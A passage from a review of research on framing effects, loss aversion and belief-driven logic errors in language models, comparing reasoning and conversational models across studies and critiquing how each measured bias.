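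This makes canonicalization a reliable remedy, since a program can apply it before the question reaches any model. But this doesn't show that a model resists framing when given both probabilities. Testing that would require prompts that still differ, for example by stating the 60% first in one and the 40% first in the other. If the recommendations still agreed, the complete information would explain the agreement. In people, DeKay found that complete descriptions reduced the framing effect but didn't eliminate it.

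The same caution applies to Payne's formal prompts. The two frames differed only in the line giving the starting state, so the models may have answered both alike partly because the wording was nearly identical.

The added instruction was less likely to work because the framed sentence was still there. The answer format probably didn't help. Zhang and colleagues asked for the recommendation first and a brief explanation last, so a model that answers without extended working had to choose its recommendation before it could write down the missing probability. The instruction also told models to state any missing information, and the startup question leaves out a lot. This could push a model towards "uncertain", the answer involved in nearly all of the changes. A fairer test would have the model write out both probabilities in one reply and give its advice in the next. Wu and colleagues found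 that separate prompts worked much better than listing the same steps in one prompt.

### Having the model rewrite the question

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, tried something similar for social stereotypes. They paired opposite frames, such as "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A". The model answers the question, rewrites it in the opposite frame, uses both versions to write a short guideline for a fair and consistent answer, and then revises its first answer. This takes four calls to the model instead of one.

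One test describes two people from different social groups and asks a question that the description doesn't answer, so the right answer is always "Unknown". Across eight small, openly available models, the method cut the difference in bias between positive and negative questions by 92% on average. Simpler methods, including instructions to treat groups equally, also helped on this test but often left a difference between frames on two other tests.

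So a model can usefully reconstruct the other frame if it gets a separate step to do it. But the reconstruction may not explain the whole improvement, because the method also cut the bias itself by 93%, and a model that nearly always answers "Unknown" can't show much bias in either frame. Lim and colleagues added the steps one at a time for a Llama model. In questions about disability, the gap between frames was 12.3 points without any remedy. Revising the answer cut it to 2.1, adding a guideline raised it to 3.4, and including the opposite version reduced it to 0.2. For questions about gender, revision alone made the gap larger, and the full method cut it only from 3.9 to 2.5.

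Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, compared rewriting a prompt with warning the model about bias. In one task, models had to classify statements from meetings of the US central bank as "hawkish" (favouring tighter monetary policy) or "dovish" (favouring looser policy). To induce loss aversion, they added text saying that choosing the correct option would bring severe punishment if it turned out to be wrong, while choosing the other option would bring none. These are GPT-4o's results on that task and on yes-or-no questions about biomedical research:

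| What GPT-4o received | Accuracy, central bank statements | Accuracy, biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt with the added text | 52% | 4% |
| The same prompt with a warning about bias | 53% | 14% |
| A version that GPT-4o had rewritten to remove bias | 96% | 90% |

Rewriting worked far better than warning, but the added text changes the incentives, so the two versions of the problem aren't equivalent. If a model assigns probability p to option A being correct, and wrongly choosing A carries a penalty of c, then choosing A has an expected penalty of (1 − p)c, while choosing B has none, however likely B is to be wrong. A model that took the threat seriously and cared only about avoiding punishment would therefore choose B unless it was certain of A. GPT-4o's wrong answers may be a sensible response to this one-sided penalty, and rewriting may have worked because it removed the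 penalty.

The benefit also depended on the model. Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.5% on the central bank statements with the added text, but only 85.2% when the model rewrote the prompt. A more elaborate method, in which the model first looks for biased sentences and names the bias, raised its score slightly, from 90.5% to 91.0%.

### Adding information without removing the frame

Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment keeps the framed options and adds text beside them on information cards. It is closer to Payne's experiment than Zhang and colleagues' is, because it offers a choice between a certain option and a gamble. The six models, all answering directly, made 11,519 choices in total.

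Each scenario had seven cards with titles such as "Benefits", "Worst case" and "Reliability", and each card gave one line about each option. A model first selected which cards to open, up to a limit of two, three or four, then read them and chose an option. The models nearly always opened as many cards as the limit allowed. In the outbreak scenario, the "Benefits" card listed 200 people guaranteed to be saved under the safe option, and the "Worst case" card listed 400 people not saved. A model that opened both saw the outcome in both wordings, whichever frame the scenario used.

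The framing gaps, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

All but one of the 18 gaps with cards were smaller than the same model's gap without them. But the models differed too much to summarize the result as "more information reduces framing." Qwen3's gap almost vanished with two cards and then grew again, while GPT-4o-mini ended up slightly more sensitive to the frame than it had been with no cards.

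GPT-4o-mini may have responded to what the extra cards contained. "Benefits" is the only card that points to an advantage of the gamble. The model opened it in 41% of runs when it could open two cards and 86% when it could open four. In the loss frame, its safe choices fell from 60% to 34% over the same range. But GPT-4.1 also opened "Benefits" much more often as the limit rose, and its gap shrank.

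Chandramouli and Gernand advise caution about the improvement because the format also changed. Without cards, a model answered in a single step, whereas with cards it chose what to read and then answered. This difference could explain some of the drop between no cards and two, but not the changes between two and four cards, where the format was the same.

The other problem is that the cards favour the safe option. In the outbreak scenario, for instance, the gamble takes effect about two weeks late and has unknown side effects. With cards, every model took the safe option at least 96% of the time in the gain frame, so the gap could shrink only if the models became more cautious in the loss frame. Reasons to avoid the gamble would make them more cautious there even if they were as sensitive to wording as before.

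Gemini's results fit this explanation. Across all versions of the scenarios, its gap fell from 30 points with no cards to 8 points with four. Yet in Chandramouli and Gernand's statistical model, the loss frame cut the odds of a safe choice by a factor of about 8 in both conditions. This looks like the same ceiling problem as in Payne's forced-choice test.

Most of the gap that remained for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one text, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". With cards, they took the safe option in 73% and 66% of those runs, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. Excluding the outbreak, their gaps were at most 3 points. This suggests that the story and the frame interact, since describing outcomes as losses of equipment, forest or money had almost no effect on these two models when they had the cards. The explicit mention of deaths could be responsible,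 or the models might recognise the outbreak as a famous problem.

Small wording changes within a frame also mattered. Chandramouli and Gernand had another model paraphrase the four original scenarios twice, keeping the numbers and the frame. Without cards, the gap varied across the three versions by 7 points for the steadiest model and 50 points for the least steady.

A group of 198 students also answered the original scenarios. Those who opened at most one card chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. Decisions made after opening more cards showed no clear difference between gains and losses. But the students decided how many cards to open, and the gain scenarios always came first and covered different topics from the loss scenarios, so opening more cards may not have affected their choices.

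### Changing the story and keeping the facts

If rewording the same story can change a model's answer, narrating the same facts differently might too. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Framing Matters* with moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They retold these two-option problems to emphasise certain values, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or make an option more vivid, and counted how often three small models changed their decision.

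Ordinary paraphrases provide a baseline, because small models often change their answers when the wording changes at all:

| Model | Values emphasised | Paraphrase | More vivid option | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.3% | 21.4% | 8.6% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% | 21.5% | 14.0% | 14.0% |

Vivid storytelling changed no more decisions than a plain paraphrase, which counts against the idea that narrative itself upsets a model's judgement. Emphasising values had a much larger effect. Hwang and colleagues say that the facts stayed the same, but in one version of their example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A moderator could reasonably treat those two posts differently. They also slanted each retelling towards the option that the model had originally rejected, so the rates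 measure how often deliberate pressure changes a model's decision, not how often its decisions would change in ordinary use.

These models did worse when told to be objective, changing about half of their decisions. Choosing between two options by coin toss would produce the same rate, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' answers in general rather than made them more sensitive to the story. All three models are small, and Zhang and colleagues' instruction did help larger ones.

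A story seems to have much less influence when a clear rule settles the decision. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested models on rule-governed institutional decisions, the kind where a story of hardship can sway a human loan officer. Emotional stories had roughly a hundredth of the effect usually found in people, even when the models were not told to ignore them. Payne's study did not include a story with a stated goal. This test resembles that missing condition, although its stories varied in emotion rather than in gain and loss wording. The result supports the suspicion that Payne's formal statement removed the framing effect partly by telling the models how to decide.

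### Consistent advice and good advice

A model that answered "uncertain" to all 2,880 of Zhang and colleagues' prompts would get a perfect score for consistency but be useless to most of the people asking. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can give stable but inappropriate advice, and most of their scenarios have no correct answer to check that advice against.

A low rate of disagreement also doesn't show which recommendation a model settled on. Stating both probabilities may not produce advice halfway between the two frames. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival rates, with or without mortality rates, leaned towards surgery, while those who saw only mortality rates were less inclined to choose it. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a review of such experiments, describes a similar pattern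 in one of them, where a more toxic but more effective treatment was less attractive under negative framing than under positive or mixed framing. If models respond as people do, canonicalization would make their advice consistent by bringing it close to the advice they already give in the gain frame. Zhang and colleagues' canonical sentence also puts the positive outcome first.

Some of the inconsistency may be reasonable. Someone who writes that her investment has a 40% chance of not paying off may be more worried than someone who writes that it has a 60% chance of success, and an attentive adviser might take that into account. Sher and McKenzie's argument about what a speaker's wording reveals applies better here than in the disease problem, because the person asking for advice chose the words. Canonicalization removes this clue along with the frame. It also leaves out how much the investor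 would gain if the startup succeeded and how much of the $8,000 she would lose if it didn't, which are the things she most needs to know.

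## Reasoning models compared with conversational models

If a model worked out the missing probability itself, the investor with the startup wouldn't need a rewritten prompt. Reasoning models seem the most likely to do that because of their extended working, but the evidence conflicts. Payne found that they responded to his frames as strongly as other models did. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik found that the leading reasoning models chose almost exactly as a risk-neutral calculator would, while conversational models did not.

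### Three pairs of bare gambles

Ge and colleagues tested 20 models and 360 people in the United States. The leading models included three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) and four conversational ones (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5). The other 13 came from the openly available Qwen and Olmo families. All the choices came from three pairs of gambles:

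| Option A | Option B | Expected values | Risk-neutral choice, wins | Risk-neutral choice, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 | A | B |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 | B | A |

The options in each of these pairs have different expected values, unlike Payne's, which are always equal. A model that calculates correctly therefore has a reason to choose one option over the other, though the reason is weak in the first pair, where the expected values differ by only about 1%.

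Ge and colleagues presented each pair as wins and as losses, and in both orders. They asked for the choice alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. They also presented each gamble as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, drawn at random with the same odds. For the first option, roughly a third of the payoffs would be 100 and the rest 0. Each model answered 324 versions of these questions, ten times each.

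For every version, Ge and colleagues recorded how often a model picked a given option. They compared this with the choices of *economicus*, an imaginary risk-neutral chooser who always picks the option with the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of choices rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The leading reasoning models had correlations between 0.86 and 1, the leading conversational models were below 0.5, and people had a correlation of 0.14. The conversational models didn't choose much like people either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 between its choices and people's.

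A low correlation with *economicus* may reflect caution rather than irrationality, and Ge and colleagues chose gambles to bring out people's departures from expected value. The correlations also reflect responses to histories more than responses to described gambles, because 48 of each model's 54 basic questions used histories.

### Whether wins and losses are two frames

Ge and colleagues found that conversational models were highly sensitive to whether a gamble involved wins or losses, even though the gambles had no story. They treat the change from wins to losses as a change of frame, but it isn't strictly a framing effect because the outcomes themselves change. A risk-neutral chooser should accept an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and avoid an 80% chance of losing the same amount.

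Their consistency score takes this into account by asking whether the choices are mirror images:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |g − (1 − l)|

Here g is the share of runs in which a model takes a particular option when the amounts are wins, and l is the share when they are losses. The trouble is that several quite different choosers get the same score. For the second pair, the results would be:

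| Chooser | Gambles on 5,000, wins | Gambles on 5,000, losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Cautious with wins and reckless with losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the certain amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The second chooser behaves as prospect theory predicts and gets a perfect score. In Kahneman and Tversky's similar problem about 3,000 and 4,000 pounds, 20% of people gambled for a win and 92% gambled to avoid a loss. They would score 1 − |0.20 − 0.08| = 0.88. This may explain why people seemed much less sensitive to framing than conversational models, which surprised Ge and colleagues.

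A conversational model's low score could mean that it avoids risk with both wins and losses. It could also mean that the model tends to pick the first option listed, since option order strongly influenced these models. The score therefore doesn't show how the model would respond to two descriptions of the same outcomes.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, did keep the outcomes the same. They gave 12 models Kahneman and Tversky's problem about receiving 1,000 or 2,000, with the amounts in dollars. In all 100 runs, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the certain $500 in the gain version and gambled in the loss version. Llama 3 70B always took the certain option in both versions. Each prompt contained both versions and an instruction to treat them separately.

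Three conversational models showed a complete framing effect with a bare gamble, so the effect doesn't require a story. However, the models may have been repeating the usual human answer to a famous problem, and the options have equal expected values. Chandramouli and Gernand avoided at least the first difficulty by using newer scenarios. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both conversational models in Ge and colleagues' test, also responded to the frame in those scenarios.

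### Asking for mathematics

Most models chose more like *economicus* when Ge and colleagues asked for a one-sentence explanation than when they asked for none. Asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement. But Claude Haiku 4.5 chose less like *economicus* when asked for either kind of explanation.

Reasoning models differed more from one another than conversational models did. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 behaved much the same whatever the prompt asked for, while Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models. Two open reasoning models, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think, changed considerably when the prompt asked for mathematics but not when it asked for a sentence.

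Ge and colleagues suggest that asking a conversational model for mathematics may only make it wordier, since its training didn't prepare it for mathematical reasoning. Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompt, which asked models to respond with "A" or "B" plus an explanation. A conversational model that followed this order chose before it wrote any mathematics, so the mathematics couldn't have affected its choice, though the request for it could have.

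The result therefore isn't evidence that calculating makes choices worse. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate explanations given before a choice from those given after it. An experimenter could test whether calculating helps by asking the model for the two expected values first and then the letter of its choice.

### From stated odds to past payoffs

Every leading model moved away from *economicus* when a history replaced the stated odds. Ge and colleagues call the difference between the two conditions the description-history (DH) gap. It was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. People, by contrast, chose more like *economicus* when given histories.

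Failure to calculate is a plausible explanation for the models' gap. A model given stated odds only has to multiply an amount by a probability, but a model given a history has to count or add up 20 to 100 payoffs for each option. A conversational model that replies with a single letter has to do this without writing anything down.

Many models chose more rationally with 100 payoffs than with 20, which doesn't fit this explanation so well because a longer list takes more work to add up. The longer lists may have helped because they represent the underlying odds more accurately. Ge and colleagues also use this finding to argue against the explanation that the lists were too long for the models to handle. Even 100 payoffs are a very small fraction of the text these models can read at once.

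### Open models with and without reasoning training

To see what makes reasoning models different, Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same family. They fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices, in which the probability of choosing option A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

where u is the subjective value of an option and β measures decisiveness. If β is near 0, the formula predicts a coin toss however much better one option is. A large β means that the model nearly always takes the option with the higher value. Ge and colleagues fitted β separately for wins and losses and capped it at 1,000. For gambles with stated odds, the results were:

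| Model | β for wins | β for losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In each pair, the version with reasoning training is far more decisive, especially about losses. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two kinds of model. In the Olmo family, the difference had already appeared after the first stage of fine-tuning.

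The values near 0 are ambiguous because the formula ignores the order of the options. A model that always took the first option would look the same as one that chose at random. Ge and colleagues also warn against reading the fitted numbers as precise estimates, but the contrast within each pair is large and consistent.

Mathematical training didn't always help models work from lists of past outcomes. When these lists replaced the stated odds, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's values fell to 7 for wins and 0.82 for losses, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking's stayed above 580. Most of the open reasoning models had a large gap between the two formats, unlike GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1.

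The comparison also does not show how the training helps. It may change how a model weighs gambles, or it may only lead the model to write out a calculation before choosing. Testing a single model with extended reasoning switched on and off would help distinguish these explanations.

### Payne's reasoning models

Payne had one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking, and his other reasoning model was o3. The table gives the average size of each model's framing scores over the seven stories, ignoring whether they were positive or negative:

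| Model | Reasoning model? | Average size of framing score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with thinking | Yes | 0.57 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.42 |
| Claude | No | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 0.43 |

The reasoning models averaged 0.50 and the conversational models 0.49. Extended thinking made no difference to Claude's average. Claude showed a statistically significant effect in six stories with thinking and in five without it. These figures support Payne's conclusion that there was "no systematic difference" between the two kinds of model.

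As described earlier, his frames often changed the facts as well as the wording, so it is harder to treat a high score as a failure of reasoning. But this doesn't explain why the same models look so rational in one study and so changeable in the other.

### Ties, stories and different models

Part of the explanation is probably that Payne's options have equal expected values and Ge and colleagues' don't. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) tested nine models on choices between a gamble and a guaranteed amount. Five of them, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble 94.3% to 99.9% of the time when it had the higher expected value and 0.2% to 10% of the time when it had the lower.

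When the two options had equal expected value, most of the nine models preferred the certain one and gambled only 10.8% to 38.1% of the time. Prospect theory described eight of the nine models best, partly because it could account for this preference. A model can therefore follow expected value closely and still have other preferences that appear in ties.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a similarly sharp response to expected value in Qwen3-4B, a small model, with thinking turned on. The model switched from the certain amount to the gamble at about the point where their expected values were equal. A weak framing effect could decide the choice only near that point.

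Thinking made models more consistent in other ways too. Tak and colleagues tested four basic requirements of expected utility theory, including transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Models met the requirements more often with thinking on. But Qwen3 still strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds, although the two had the same expected value.

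Ties in expected value can't be the whole explanation, however, because the options also tied in Payne's forced-choice notation, where the frame didn't affect o3's choices. A story may affect a reasoning model most when the options tie and the story gives other reasons to choose between them.

Two other results fit this idea. The newer models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested mostly chose according to the numbers, regardless of the story, and the expected values in those choices usually differed. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, where a stated rule settled each decision, emotional stories didn't measurably change the decisions of o3-mini or DeepSeek-R1. The average shifts were +0.7 and −3.3 percentage points, both well within the range of chance, and no single scenario showed a measurable shift. However, neither experiment compared gain and loss wording, and emotional stories also had little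 effect on conversational models in the second experiment.

Some text can even lead a model to choose the option with the lower expected value. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3 with a description of mild fear, it never gambled, however good the gamble was. A description of anger made it gamble more, even when the gamble had the lower expected value. In one example of its reasoning, the model concludes that it should gamble but declines on the assumption that the user wants it to show fear.

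This resembles playing a role more than miscalculating. Payne's prompts also assign a role, such as the leader of State A or the head coach, and a reasoning model may be better at working out how such a person would behave. Tak and colleagues found that thinking made models more responsive to emotional prompts. An experimenter could test the role-playing explanation in Payne's stories by asking for the model's own recommendation instead of putting it in charge.

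### GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 in management stories

GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, two of the three leading reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study, did much less well in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026). This weakens another possible explanation, that Ge and colleagues tested better reasoning models. Kraishan took 30 management scenarios from the collection by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases, including framing and loss aversion. Each scenario had a plain version and a version designed to produce the bias. The models answered on a 7-point or 11-point scale instead of choosing between gambles.

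Bias was measured as the difference between the average answers to the two versions, as a share of the scale. It averaged 0.299 for GPT-5.1 with thinking on and 0.243 with thinking off. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.275, compared with 0.249 for its conversational relative DeepSeek-V3. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Qwen pair also showed slightly more bias with reasoning. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but none of them suggests that reasoning reduced bias.

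Kraishan also varied how long the models could think, but bias didn't reliably fall in any model as it thought for longer. This is a weak test for GPT-5.1, which used only about 117 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer whatever the limit. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is more informative because that model averaged around 1,600 tokens.

The frame shifted all seven models' answers in the opposite direction from people's. Only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself, worked as it does in people. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, which extra thinking had not done. However, five scenarios are too few to rule out chance.

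GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 can choose almost perfectly between bare gambles and still respond to irrelevant details in a management story. Differences between models can't explain that contrast, since the same models show both results, but the tasks differ in several ways besides the story. The evidence on framing alone is also mixed. Kraishan cites a study by Knipper and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model resisted framing better than most models but did no better on other biases. But when Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5 for advice, it changed about a third of its recommendations with the frame.

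None of these experiments gave a current reasoning model the same gamble with and without a story, in true gain and loss frames, and with both equal and unequal expected values. GPT-5.1 would be a good model to test first because its choices between bare gambles are so close to risk-neutral.

### Questions about beliefs and questions about preferences

Bini and colleagues' other questions suggest that the kind of task matters more generally. Ten of their 16 questions concern beliefs, and these have right answers that follow from the rules of probability. One tests the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of heads makes tails more likely. The other six concern preferences, such as attitudes to loss or delay, where the main fault is inconsistency. They asked each question 100 times and counted the questions on which most of a model's answers were rational or matched the usual human error:

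| Model | Belief questions, mostly rational (of 10) | Preference questions, mostly human-like (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

As models improved, they answered more belief questions correctly, but they also gave human-like answers to more preference questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two belief questions correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, and the more advanced Claude 3 Opus did so for four.

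All 12 models date from 2022 to 2024 and none is a reasoning model, so these trends may not have continued. As Kraishan recounts, Hagendorff and colleagues found in 2023 that the intuitive errors of earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Judging by the trends across the 12 models, that improvement did not extend to every kind of error.

Bini and colleagues' definition of a rational preference is debatable in places. For the problem about receiving 1,000 or 2,000 dollars, they count a model as rational only if it takes the certain option in both versions. A model that gambles both times is just as consistent, and a risk-neutral model could choose either option.

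Bini and colleagues also tried using instructions to make the models more rational. In one sentence, they asked a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs. Asking it to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share for preferences by 3.9 points.

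Longer instructions worked less well. On three questions based on prospect theory, one prompt added a four-step procedure to the sentence about the rational investor. The model had to list the possible levels of wealth, assign each a utility, weight the utilities by their probabilities and add them up. This didn't reduce the biases. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described, cut rational answers by about 29 points and raised human-like ones by about 20.

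Bini and colleagues blame information overload. The summary's detailed account of how people choose may also have given the models a pattern to copy, despite the warning. The four-step procedure may have failed because the basic prompt asked for the choice first, then a confidence level, and then an explanation of fewer than 50 words. If the models kept to that format, they had to choose before they could carry out any of the steps.

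The same difficulty arises in Ge and colleagues' requests for mathematics. Reasoning models avoid it because they can calculate before replying, whatever format the prompt requires. This alone may explain some of their advantage on bare gambles, and a conversational model might catch up if the prompt let it calculate before answering.

### Medical questions

Reasoning might also protect against bias on medical questions, since they too have right answers. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* introduced the BiasMedQA test, which adds text to medical exam questions to produce one of seven biases known from studies of doctors. The added text lowered the accuracy of earlier models by 10% to 26%.

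*LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* used the test's 1,273 cases to compare Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning versions of the same models. The reasoning versions were more accurate overall. Their odds of a correct answer were 4.0 times as high for Llama and 3.6 times as high for Qwen. (If a model is right 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5, and multiplying them by 4 gives 6, or about 86%.)

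But neither reasoning version resisted the biases consistently. Llama's was more vulnerable than its conversational version to some of them, including recency bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis seen recently. The odds ratio for that bias was 0.5. If this multiplies the overall advantage of 4.0, the reasoning version would still have had twice the conversational version's odds of a correct answer when the prompt contained the biasing text.

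Showing the models examples of biased answers reduced bias much more than telling them to avoid it. The examples cut the odds of a biased answer by 75% for Qwen and about 90% for Llama, while the instruction cut them by 40% for both.

Reasoning did seem to help in a different medical setting. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated conversations in which patients' own biases distorted what they told a model. Diagnostic accuracy fell substantially across six models, and changes to the prompt offered limited protection. Pairing a conversational model with a reasoning model recovered most of the lost accuracy. The pairing adds both a second model and extra reasoning, so this design doesn't show which of them led to the recovery.

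*Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* compared reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google with 2,507 physicians on ten scenarios. One model avoided six of the ten biases, but its recommendations were inflexible, so its resistance to bias isn't much use to a patient. All the models' answers differed significantly from the physicians'.

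## Believable content and logical form

Logic problems test the influence of wording more cleanly than risky choices do, because each problem has a right answer. A model that rejects a gamble with people's lives may be responding sensibly to the scenario. In a logic problem, the subject matter is irrelevant by definition, so a model that judges the same argument differently when it is about dolphins than when it is about X, Y and Z has made at least one mistake.

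An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The premises don't have to be true in fact. People often confuse validity with believability, and psychologists call the result a content effect, a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. Most tests use syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give these two examples:

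| | Valid but unbelievable | Invalid but believable |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | All things that have fins live in the desert | All flowers need water |
| Second premise | Dolphins have fins | Roses need water |
| Conclusion | Dolphins live in the desert | Roses are flowers |
| Form | All X are Y. All Z are X. So all Z are Y. | All X are Y. All Z are Y. So all Z are X. |

The first argument is valid because if everything with fins lived in the desert, dolphins would have to live there too. The second, about roses, is invalid because other things besides flowers need water. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) has an example of the same form in which the flaw is easier to see: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, so mice are insects. Someone who judges by believability will get both arguments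 in the table wrong, but the versions with letters have no content to believe or disbelieve.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found that language models, like people, judged syllogisms more accurately when the conclusions were plausible. Their work was first posted in 2022 and published in 2024. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe this result in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*.

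### Direct answers and step-by-step working

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten openly available models. They built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and covered all 64 possible pairs of premises. The models judged a held-out 30% of these arguments, first with a one-word reply and then after step-by-step working. Here is how often four of the models were right:

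| Model | Reply | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Content effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | One word | 100% | 29% | 93% | 81% | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Working first | 96% | 71% | 98% | 93% | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | One word | 100% | 61% | 98% | 68% | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Working first | 99% | 93% | 100% | 87% | 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | One word | 97% | 61% | 97% | 91% | 21 |
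| Qwen3-14B | Working first | 99% | 98% | 100% | 98% | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | One word | 96% | 90% | 92% | 86% | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Working first | 99% | 87% | 99% | 98% | 6 |

The last column averages two differences in accuracy:

content effect = ½ × [(valid believable − valid unbelievable) + (invalid unbelievable − invalid believable)]

Qwen2.5-32B's one-word replies score ½ × [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)], or about 35 points. A model that judged only by believability would score 100.

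Working through the problem before answering reduced the content effect in nine of the ten models. The exception was Qwen3-32B, which had the smallest effect to begin with. Working through these logic problems can settle the answer, whereas calculation in Payne's stories could only show that the options were tied.

Poddar and colleagues found no such benefit from telling models to think step by step. But their prompt also required a one-word reply, so a model without extended reasoning could not write out the steps.

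Maraia and colleagues did let models write out their reasoning, and much of the bias remained. They measured bias as the gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and belief agree and those where they conflict, then scored each model by multiplying its accuracy by 1 minus its bias. Writing out the reasoning raised this score from 51 to 82 (out of 100) for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 30 to 34 for Mistral-7B. Most of the models were older than the ones Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, and the prompt asked them to finish within a few sentences.

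One of the failures shows how an outside belief can enter a model's reasoning. The premises were that all cows are mammals and that some mammals are not birds, and the conclusion was that no birds are cows. The model's answer was that the argument is valid, and its explanation relied on the fact that a bird is not a mammal, which is true but is not one of the premises.

### What counts as the right answer

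The right answer to a logic problem depends on what its words mean. In everyday English, "some guests have left" suggests that others are still there. Logicians take "some" to mean at least one and possibly all, much as Mandel's readers took "200" to mean at least 200. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) compared reasoning models with their extended thinking on and off. Thinking led 30 of 40 open models to read "some", "or" or both more literally, and four to read them less literally. Some of the accuracy that models gain from working through a syllogism may therefore come from reading these words as logicians do, rather than from ignoring their beliefs.

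A test's wording can also be at fault. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, expected models to accept that people who must look after their health "can choose to" do so, since whatever is obligatory is also permitted. GPT-4o rejected the inference because "can choose to" implies that the matter is optional. The benchmark counts this as an error, but the objection is reasonable.

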